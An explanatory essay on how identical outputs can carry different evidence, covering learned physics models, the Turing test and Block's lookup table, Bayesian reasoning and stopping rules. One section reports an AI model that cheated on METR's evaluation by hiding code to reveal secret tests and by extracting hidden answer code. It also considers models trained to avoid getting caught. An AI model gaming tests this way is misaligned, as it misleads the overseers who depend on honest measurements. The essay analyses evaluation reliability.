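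Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

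The task was possible, since a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave predictions from which the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples. But this comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also needs a stronger pull to turn it, so it follows the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the network's training. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, the network then only had to work out the effect of distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the program did not find Newton's law.

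A smaller test used three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law. Each model was given the positions in an orbit and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

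A similar experiment with the board game Othello shows what a network may learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always produce a legal next move. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in a way that left the same moves legal. It had retained enough information about the board to predict legal moves. This partial information was still useful for other tasks. After further training, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves could identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch.

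Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the form of the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore started with no information that interval 3,500 is next to 3,501 and far from 7. It never fully learned these distances, so it couldn't discover a law that depends on them.

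Liu's team gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, although the networks may not use everything the researchers could read from them.

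The Keplerian network made the better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the network closer to the real mechanism did worse in familiar conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in conditions unlike its training. It should, for example, when a spacecraft in orbit briefly fires its engine and moves onto a new ellipse. A network that calculates the force can predict the new path from the first two positions after the burn, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix the old path with the new one.

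Even a model that has learned the right kind of mechanism can fail in new conditions. All of Liu's simulations used the same sun, so a network that had learned the force would still make wrong predictions around a heavier one. Newton's law is also inaccurate in some cases. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts, a discrepancy that Einstein's theory of gravity explains.

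### Two networks that draw the same skull

New conditions can also include changes to the imitation itself, such as further training to do something more. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The original came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar's team trained a copy with the same layout by the standard method, which starts from random connection strengths and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error.

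The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the face appeared in the early layers, and separate parts controlled features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the copy, symmetry appeared only in the final layer. Varying a single connection in the bred network might open the mouth wider or close one eye, while the same kind of change in the copy distorted the whole picture. The researchers call the copy's structure "fractured" because it stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others.

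The copy still looked disorderly when the researchers examined combinations of its units instead of single ones, and when they changed many connections at once in random directions. A serious limitation is that the two networks give the same colour for every point in the picture, so no question about the picture could expose the difference. It matters only to someone who wants to alter the network or build on it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this distinction when it discusses the study, arguing that two networks can match in everything an observer sees yet differ once someone intervenes.

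One picture is also limited evidence about large AI systems. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn to store symmetry only once. Their evidence from language models consists mainly of odd failures. GPT-3, for example, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that it could have learned more cases without acquiring a single method of adding, just as the copied skull is correct at every point without a single representation of its symmetry. That is possible, but GPT-4's correct answers can't be evidence for it, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

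### When is an imitation good enough?

An imitation is good enough when conditions are stable, it has been right across the range where people will use it, and its mistakes do little harm. If the range is small enough to test completely, as it was for the Clock and Pizza networks, an imitation that passes every test cannot give a wrong answer within that range, even if it works differently inside. In most other cases, the test has to include the situations that matter most, because an average can hide errors in them, as it did with the cyclones.

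How people use the predictions partly determines whether conditions will stay stable. A shop can fairly safely use Centaur to predict which of two products customers will choose if it only wants to know how much of each to order. If it uses the predictions to set prices, and customers notice, they may start to choose differently, as the workers and firms in Lucas's argument did.

Even very rare mistakes can make an imitation not worth using if they cost enough. Suppose a port saves £100 a day, or £36,500 a year, by using an emulator instead of a physical model, but the emulator misses one extreme storm every 20 years that the physical model would have caught. The emulator is worth using if the missed warning costs £200,000, an average loss of £10,000 a year, but not if it costs £10 million, an average loss of £500,000 a year. The port can't use tests on ordinary days to learn how often such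 storms will occur.

The port could use the emulator most of the time and run the physical model only when an extreme storm seems possible. But it should not rely on the emulator to detect that possibility, because the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could not forecast one. The port needs a separate warning sign, such as unusually warm sea water, or has to run the physical model regularly and compare the two forecasts.

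## Does intelligent behaviour make a system intelligent, whatever happens inside it?

If an imitation matched the original in every condition, its users could rely on it, but people could still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Alan Turing thought that conversation should settle the question for machines, as it does for people. His critics answer that a machine could in principle give all the right replies without thinking, by looking them up. Much of the argument since then has been about whether a machine that nobody could build counts against Turing's view.

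### Turing's proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman answer a judge's questions by teleprinter from another room. The judge has to work out which is the woman, and the man tries to mislead the judge. Turing then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the standard version today, the machine plays alongside any person, and the judge has to say which of the two is human.

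Turing's test uses typed conversation to hide features he thought irrelevant, such as a machine's looks and voice, while still allowing questions on almost any subject, including chess and poetry.

Turing trusted conversation as a test because we judge other people the same way. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to check would be to be that person. In practice, he wrote, people adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

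Turing compared the imitation game to an oral exam, which shows whether a pupil understands something or has learned it by rote. In his example, an examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet's first line. The candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, a reply that a recording of the sonnet could not give.

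Turing accepted that a machine might think quite differently from a person and fail his test for that reason. But he thought that if a machine did pass, this objection to the test need not trouble anyone. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of Turing's essay, said that Turing meant the essay less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.

### A machine that passed

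In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the standard version of the test with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from a recruitment site. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. One of the systems was ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

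In some games, the researchers told the language models to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and mostly answered in fewer than five words. Over 1,023 games, the judges chose the machine over the real person this often:

| System | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

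A judge who guesses will pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than that, so it seemed human more often than the people did. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 and Llama met that easier standard even without the persona.

In an earlier test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people. The newer test is probably harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person.

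The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model better at reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often gave reasons about style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI system. Jones and Bergen say the test measures how human a system seems and does not directly test intelligence.

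*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the conversations in such tests are short and typed, and that the judges don't know the people they talk to. It adds that experienced judges do better, though Jones and Bergen found no effect of experience that held in both of their groups.

These faults resemble those of the test that RANDOM-PARRY passed, and longer tests and expert judges might correct them. The lookup-table objection is more serious because it applies even if the judges never make a mistake.

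### The lookup table

In 1956 the information theorist Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could pass Turing's test with a stored list of responses. The philosopher Ned Block developed this into a detailed argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block starts by making Turing's position as strong as he can. A program like ELIZA may fool human judges, and they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, so Block removes the judge from the definition. Under the revised definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

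Block then describes a machine that fits this definition. In one hour, a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences. Some of these strings are conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. A huge team of programmers could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

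Because the machine looks up the whole conversation so far, it can refer back to something the judge said at the start. It will reply sensibly to anything the judge says for an hour. But it only matches strings, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block supports this with a story about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so in effect they play each other. Spectators who think he is a genius will change their minds when they learn his method, although his moves remain just as good.

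Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Block rules out at least one kind of process but doesn't require any particular one, so his condition is far weaker than Pylyshyn's strict standard for a model of the mind.

### How large would the table be?

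English is so predictable that each extra character adds only about one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. So there are about 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, plausible texts of 1,000 characters (under 200 words). The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if every atom could store a whole text, the table could not hold all the plausible texts of 266 characters.

Block calculates an even larger number for a one-hour test. He assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations.

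A machine could use a smaller table by storing just one reply to each possible sequence of remarks by the judge. The number of replies would then depend only on the judge's half of the conversation, so a conversation of 1,000 characters would need about 2^500, or 3 × 10^150, replies. Block's one-hour test would need about 10^750. Limiting the judge to a small vocabulary would also shrink the table, but its size would still grow exponentially with the length of the test.

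### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put this objection to Block in 1978. According to Block, Dennett would count a system as intelligent if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion in searching. In "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that passing the test can't logically prove intelligence but can come so close that the difference has no practical importance. If a judge might type any of 3 × 10^150 things, a machine with 10^80 stored replies would have a reply ready for fewer than one in 10^70 of them. If the machine still replies sensibly again and again, it must be working the replies out.

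The language models in Jones and Bergen's test are not complete lookup tables. Llama, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A judge who types only 120 characters can choose from roughly 10^36 plausible texts, far too many for Llama to store a separate reply to each.

This rules out a complete table but not other unintelligent methods. ELIZA fits in about 200 lines of code, and judges chose it over a person 23 per cent of the time. Block suggests a machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks. It would do best with judges who keep to small talk, because programmers can anticipate many of their remarks. Passing is therefore much better evidence of intelligence when judges ask questions that nobody planned for, such as the one Turing's examiner asks about Christmas.

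Block replies to Dennett that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence meant the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. But we can describe one without contradiction, so the definition is wrong even if the machine is physically impossible. Block compares this definition to a definition of life that accidentally includes paper clips. We can reject that definition without having a better one.

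Block also argues that Dennett concedes the main point with this amendment, since a limit on searching is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He adds that the condition is hard to get right. Some version of his machine may qualify if a system only has to delay combinatorial explosion for long enough. But if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because nobody knows whether the brain avoids it.

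Block's argument works against a behavioural definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a real machine that passes is likely to be unintelligent. It also relies on intuitions that may be unreliable, because they concern a machine larger than the universe. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A machine built for an hour of conversation obviously behaves differently from a person in the 61st minute, when it has no reply to give. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

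Another of Block's examples is a computer that works out how you would reply by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so its search doesn't grow exponentially. Block thinks it is unintelligent too, but admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. It is far less clear that this computer doesn't think, because it tracks everything in your brain and so has much more going on inside it than a machine that matches strings.

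### Who made the table?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in his essay "GAZP vs. GLUT" (2008) where such a table could have come from. (GLUT stands for "giant lookup table".) His subject was consciousness, but the argument also applies to intelligence. The table could not realistically have arisen by chance. If someone types 1,000 characters at random from 26 letters and a space, the odds against producing any plausible English are about 10^1130 to 1. Something must have worked out the replies, and Yudkowsky thinks we should look for the mind there.

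Block accepts much of this. If his machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, whose sensible replies also come from someone else. But unlike the person at the other end of a radio, the programmers never hear the questions, because they finish their work before the conversation begins.

Block says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not that of the people who built it. He compares this to our intelligence, which is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

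Yudkowsky's argument gives anyone who finds a working lookup table good reason to believe a mind was behind it. But it doesn't explain why the table itself is unintelligent. Block imagines the same table arising by cosmic accident. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

### The Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching and copying symbols, and passes out replies as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that the man lacks.

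Block's machine has the wrong kind of process, and a machine with a better one might be intelligent. Searle claims that running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program, even if it simulates the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, two systems could run the same program step by step, and one could understand while the other did not.

The best-known reply is that the man is part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Block makes a weaker claim than Searle. He thinks some systems in which people shuffle symbols would be intelligent, but others wouldn't be, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states.

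### Seven features of a process

Richardson and colleagues try to describe what an intelligent process must include, which Block said he could not do in detail. They hold that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, not the finished product. They identify seven features of this activity:

- making many attempts and revising them;
- returning to the same work over time and building on it;
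- tolerating uncertainty without settling on an answer too soon;
- changing course when the material resists, as when a proof doesn't work;
- judging which problems are worthwhile and how to frame them;
- answering to other people's objections;
- being changed by the work, as someone becomes a scientist by doing science.

A system doesn't need a brain to have some of these features. When a honeybee swarm chooses a new nest site, for example, scouts recruit others to the sites they have found and signal scouts for rival sites to stop recruiting. The swarm commits to one site only as evidence builds up.

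By this standard, two systems match to the extent that they share the seven features, even if they carry them out differently. The standard is stricter than matching outputs but looser than matching algorithms. Richardson and colleagues call it "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's version "hard equivalence". They judge that current AI agents carry out some features, such as making and revising attempts, but only appear to have others. None truly frames its own problem, because every system receives its objective from a person.

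They propose four tests, which they call process audits, to give to people and machines alike:

| Test | What the solver faces | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed problem | A question with too little information for a single answer | Noticing this and holding back from a confident answer |
| Change partway through | New information in the middle of the task | Revising the approach |
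| Challenge | Someone disputes the current answer | Dealing with the objection instead of giving in or just writing more |
| Return | The same or a related problem in a later session, without the stored record of the earlier one | Using what it learned, for example by not repeating a mistake |

Nobody has yet carried out these audits. Existing benchmarks cover parts of three of the audits, but researchers have not used those benchmarks to compare people and machines.

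Some of the evidence for the proposal comes from an experiment in which school students with unrestricted access to an AI system solved more mathematics practice problems, but scored 17 per cent lower than other students once they lost access. This suggests people need to do the work themselves to develop an ability, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists of doing that work. An expert who sees the answer at once shows few of the seven features, while a beginner who struggles for an hour may show most of them. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could get a higher score.

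The audits also judge a process by behaviour, such as what people say as they think aloud and the steps a machine records. In principle, Block's programmers could store drafts, second thoughts and good answers to every objection, and the machine would then pass the first three audits. It could also pass the fourth if it kept its place in the stored conversation between sessions. But the examiners would have to look inside the machine to decide whether that place was a memory or part of the record they had meant to remove.

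### The case for judging by behaviour

Jones and Bergen defend Turing's test as one kind of evidence among several. A model may do well on a fixed set of questions because it has memorised the answers or learned a shortcut, whereas a human judge can follow up on any weakness in a reply. They also think it makes no real difference whether the model or the people who wrote its prompt deserve credit for passing, since developers could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt.

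They also argue that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. Their own results make this doubtful. If judges choose mainly by style, a machine can win with a more convincing one, and GPT-4.5 went from losing most games to winning most of them when it received different instructions about how to write. The argument would be stronger if judges asked harder questions. Judges who said strange things or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, but few tried this.

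Turing's comparison with other people also has a weakness. We judge people by how they talk, but we also know that they have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did, which gives us a reason to think their conversation comes from something like our own thinking. We don't have that reason with a machine, so the same conversation is weaker evidence about what is happening inside it.

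## When do identical outputs count as different evidence?

An output is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Those likelihoods depend on the process that produced the output, so the same words or numbers can be strong evidence from one source and worthless from another. But some details of the process make no difference, and a good enough check on the output can make its source irrelevant.

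### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false).

The two probabilities on the right are likelihoods, and the number in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose one in five cars of a certain age has worn brakes, so the odds are 1 to 4. A careful mechanic reports worn brakes in 90 per cent of the cars that have them and in 10 per cent of the cars that don't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the report raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69 per cent. A dishonest mechanic tells every customer that the brakes are worn, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. Both mechanics give the same report, and the dishonest one is sometimes right,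 but only the careful mechanic's report is evidence about the brakes.

The neighbour's copied report of a number plate also has a ratio of 1, for anyone who has already heard the first report.

### Monty Hall

In a puzzle named after the television host Monty Hall, a player picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host opens one of the other two doors, shows a goat, and offers to let the player switch to the last door. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in 1990 that the player should switch, thousands of readers wrote to tell her that switching made no difference.

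The answer depends on how the host chose the door. Suppose the player picks door 1 in 600 games, with the car behind each door in 200 of them. One host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, choosing at random if both remaining doors hide goats. Another host doesn't know where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random.

| Where the car is | Games | Knowing host opens door 3 and shows a goat | Random host opens door 3 and shows a goat |
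|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Door 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The knowing host shows a goat behind door 3 in 300 games, and switching wins 200 (two thirds) of them. The random host does so in 200 games, and switching wins 100 (half) of them. The player sees the same open door and the same goat with either host. But the knowing host must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and opens it only half the time if the car is behind door 1, so seeing the goat is evidence for door 2. The random host is equally likely to open door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so seeing the goat doesn't favor either door.

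The odds change if the host follows a different rule. If the player has picked door 1 and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 whenever it hides a goat, then seeing him open door 3 leaves the car equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, but seeing him open door 2 proves that it is behind door 3. Hall pointed out in a 1991 interview that a host who doesn't have to offer a switch could offer it only to players who had already picked the car, in which case switching would always lose.

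### Selected evidence

A source can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to report. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a clear example in his essay "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?" (2007). A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and says that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. The odds that the coin favours heads depend on the speaker's rule for what to report:

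| Speaker's rule | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 8 to 1 |
| Report every head and no tails | 1 to 16 |
| Report these three heads only if all ten tosses make it over 98% likely that the coin favours heads | At least 64 to 1 |

Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them. Under the first rule, the listener learns of three heads and nothing else. Under the second, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. Under the third, at least eight of the ten must have been heads.

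A listener who doesn't know the rule has to consider how likely each rule was to produce this report. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker was equally likely to have chosen three tosses at random beforehand or to have listed all the heads. The odds come to about 1.05 to 1, so the listener learns almost nothing about the coin from three true reports of heads.

Yudkowsky's essay "The Bottom Line", from the same year, applies the idea to arguments. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond and then fills the space above with reasons. A curious investigator examines both boxes, lists all the signs and only then writes a conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that what a conclusion is evidence of depends on what decided it. The arguer's conclusion depends on who paid, and no argument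 added afterwards can change that.

Even if the two sheets are word for word the same, a buyer who can't see the boxes should trust only the investigator's. The reasons on the arguer's sheet may still be good, though. A buyer who can examine both boxes can look for whatever the arguer left out, and once the buyer has all the signs, the writer's motive no longer matters.

Scientists select evidence when they run many tests and publish the best. Suppose a trial finds an effect 80 per cent of the time if a drug works and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16. Now suppose the researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, only one of which the drug would affect if it worked, and publish any that come out positive. They will have something to publish 64 per cent of the time if the drug doesn't work (1 − 0.95^20) and 92 per cent of the time if it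 does. The ratio falls to 1.4, even though the published result may look identical.

Unreported failures matter in a different way for mathematical proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In October it released a much larger collection, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had tried. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent.

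A correct proof is still correct if the model failed on thousands of other problems. But those failures affect how much we can learn about the model from the release, and how far to trust any proof that nobody has checked. Suppose a model writes a convincing but wrong proof for one in every hundred problems it can't solve, and its developer publishes 400 convincing proofs. About 1 of them will be wrong if the model tried 500 problems, and about 36 if it tried 4,000. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too.

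### The likelihood principle

Many statisticians hold that the rule for when to stop collecting data should make no difference to what the data show. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a coin is biased towards heads, tosses it 12 times and gets 3 tails, the third on the last toss.

The usual test calculates a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the experimenter planned to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least this extreme are 0, 1, 2 or 3 tails. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 qualify, so p = 299/4,096 = 0.073.

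But the experimenter may have planned to stop at the third tail. A result at least this extreme is then one where the third tail takes 12 or more tosses to appear, which happens if the first 11 contain no more than two tails. Of the 2,048 sequences of 11 tosses, 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 qualify, so p = 67/2,048 = 0.033. Many researchers reject a hypothesis when p is below 0.05, and by that standard the same 12 tosses are enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the second plan but not under the first.

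The likelihoods behave differently. If the chance of a tail is q, the probability of the result is

12 tosses planned: 220 × q³(1 − q)⁹

stopping at the third tail: 55 × q³(1 − q)⁹.

The first number is larger because three tails can be arranged among 12 tosses in 220 ways, but in only 55 if the last toss must be tails. Since 220 and 55 don't depend on q, they cancel when we compare two values of q. Under either plan, the tosses favour a coin that lands tails a quarter of the time over a fair one by 4.8 to 1.

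According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about an unknown quantity lies in these ratios, so both plans give the same evidence. The idea is appealing because the experimenter's plan didn't affect the coin, and it seems odd that 12 tosses should become stronger evidence because of what someone would have done if the tosses had come out differently. The statistician Leonard Savage recalled in 1962 that he had found the idea scandalous when he first heard it ten years earlier, but by then he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

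In 1962, Allan Birnbaum gave a formal argument that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas most statisticians already accepted. The first is that we can ignore details of the data whose probability does not depend on the unknown quantity. The second is that when an experiment is chosen at random, only the experiment actually performed matters. If a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a precise scale and a crude one, and uses the precise one, its staff should judge the measurement by that scale's accuracy, not by the average accuracy of both. Some still dispute the proof, including the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who published a detailed criticism of it in 2014.

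### Why statisticians disagree about stopping

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would lead to mistakes if people used it repeatedly. By that standard the stopping rule matters, because a researcher can keep collecting data until the result looks good. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that someone who tests at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually.

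Bayesians reply that the fault lies with the p-value. Someone might name an alternative to a fair coin in advance, then toss until the likelihood ratio favors that alternative by 20 to 1. If the coin is fair, they have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that ratio, however long they toss. This limit no longer holds if they choose the alternative afterwards to fit the tosses, which is another way of reporting the best of many tests.

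The two schools are partly answering different questions. A regulator who approves hundreds of drugs a year needs to know how often it will approve a useless one under its rules, so it has good reason to ask for the stopping rule in advance. Someone who wants to know whether this particular coin is biased can reasonably count only the tosses as evidence. Even some Bayesians consider the plan when they choose starting probabilities, because one standard formula for choosing them, by Harold Jeffreys, gives different probabilities for the two plans.

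Bayesians can ignore the experimenter's plan but not Monty Hall's, because his choice of door depends on where the car is, even after we account for everything the player has seen. The experimenter's decision to stop depends only on tosses that appear in the report. The plan leads to the same decision after the same tosses whatever the coin's bias, so it doesn't affect the likelihood ratio.

The stopping rule also matters to Bayesians if this condition fails. Suppose an assistant secretly weighs the coin and then signals when to stop, or five people toss the coin 12 times each and report only the most lopsided set. The report might still be 3 tails in 12 tosses, but its probability would no longer be proportional to q³(1 − q)⁹, so the likelihood principle would not allow us to ignore how the assistant chose when to stop or how the five people chose what to report.

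### When an AI model cheats on the test

People who disagree about how to score an output may disagree about what it is evidence of. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours.

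GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task didn't allow. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

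| Scoring of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model that has read the answer will pass whether or not it could have done the work, so its pass is like the dishonest mechanic's report. That is a good reason not to count the pass as a success. METR normally counts it as a failure, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried.

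Leaving out the runs with cheating inflates a model's success rate if the model cheats mostly when a task is hard. Suppose a model solves 4 of 10 long tasks, fails 3 and cheats on 3 that it couldn't have solved. Its true success rate is 40 per cent, but leaving out the runs with cheating raises the measured rate to 4 out of 7, or 57 per cent. In METR's test, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

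METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also warned that the amount of cheating may depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have changed the result.

The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. The same clean record could result from a model that has stopped cheating, which would be good news, or from one that training has taught to avoid getting caught.

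OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions and that it understood the review to be about trade secrets, but it still asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. How much weight the favourable parts deserve depends on whether an unfavourable report would also have appeared.

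### Checks that make the source irrelevant

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included 2^67 − 1 in a list of numbers that he believed to be prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it isn't, but his method didn't find any factors. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in New York at which, according to a well-known story, he didn't say a word. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied two other numbers by hand, and sat down to applause:

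193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2^67 − 1.

Cole later said that the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them in an hour with a pencil. Once we have done the multiplication, it doesn't matter whether the numbers came from Cole, a computer or a dream. The check screens off the source, meaning that

probability of the claim, given the check and the source = probability of the claim, given the check.

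Someone who dreamt the factors of a number might not have known they were right before multiplying them, but the factors are just as good.

Multiplying Cole's two factors proves that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but not that the factors themselves are prime (they are) or that Cole spent three years looking for them. The check is also a process that can go wrong, since people make mistakes in long multiplication. But if several people repeat it independently, their mistakes are unlikely to agree.

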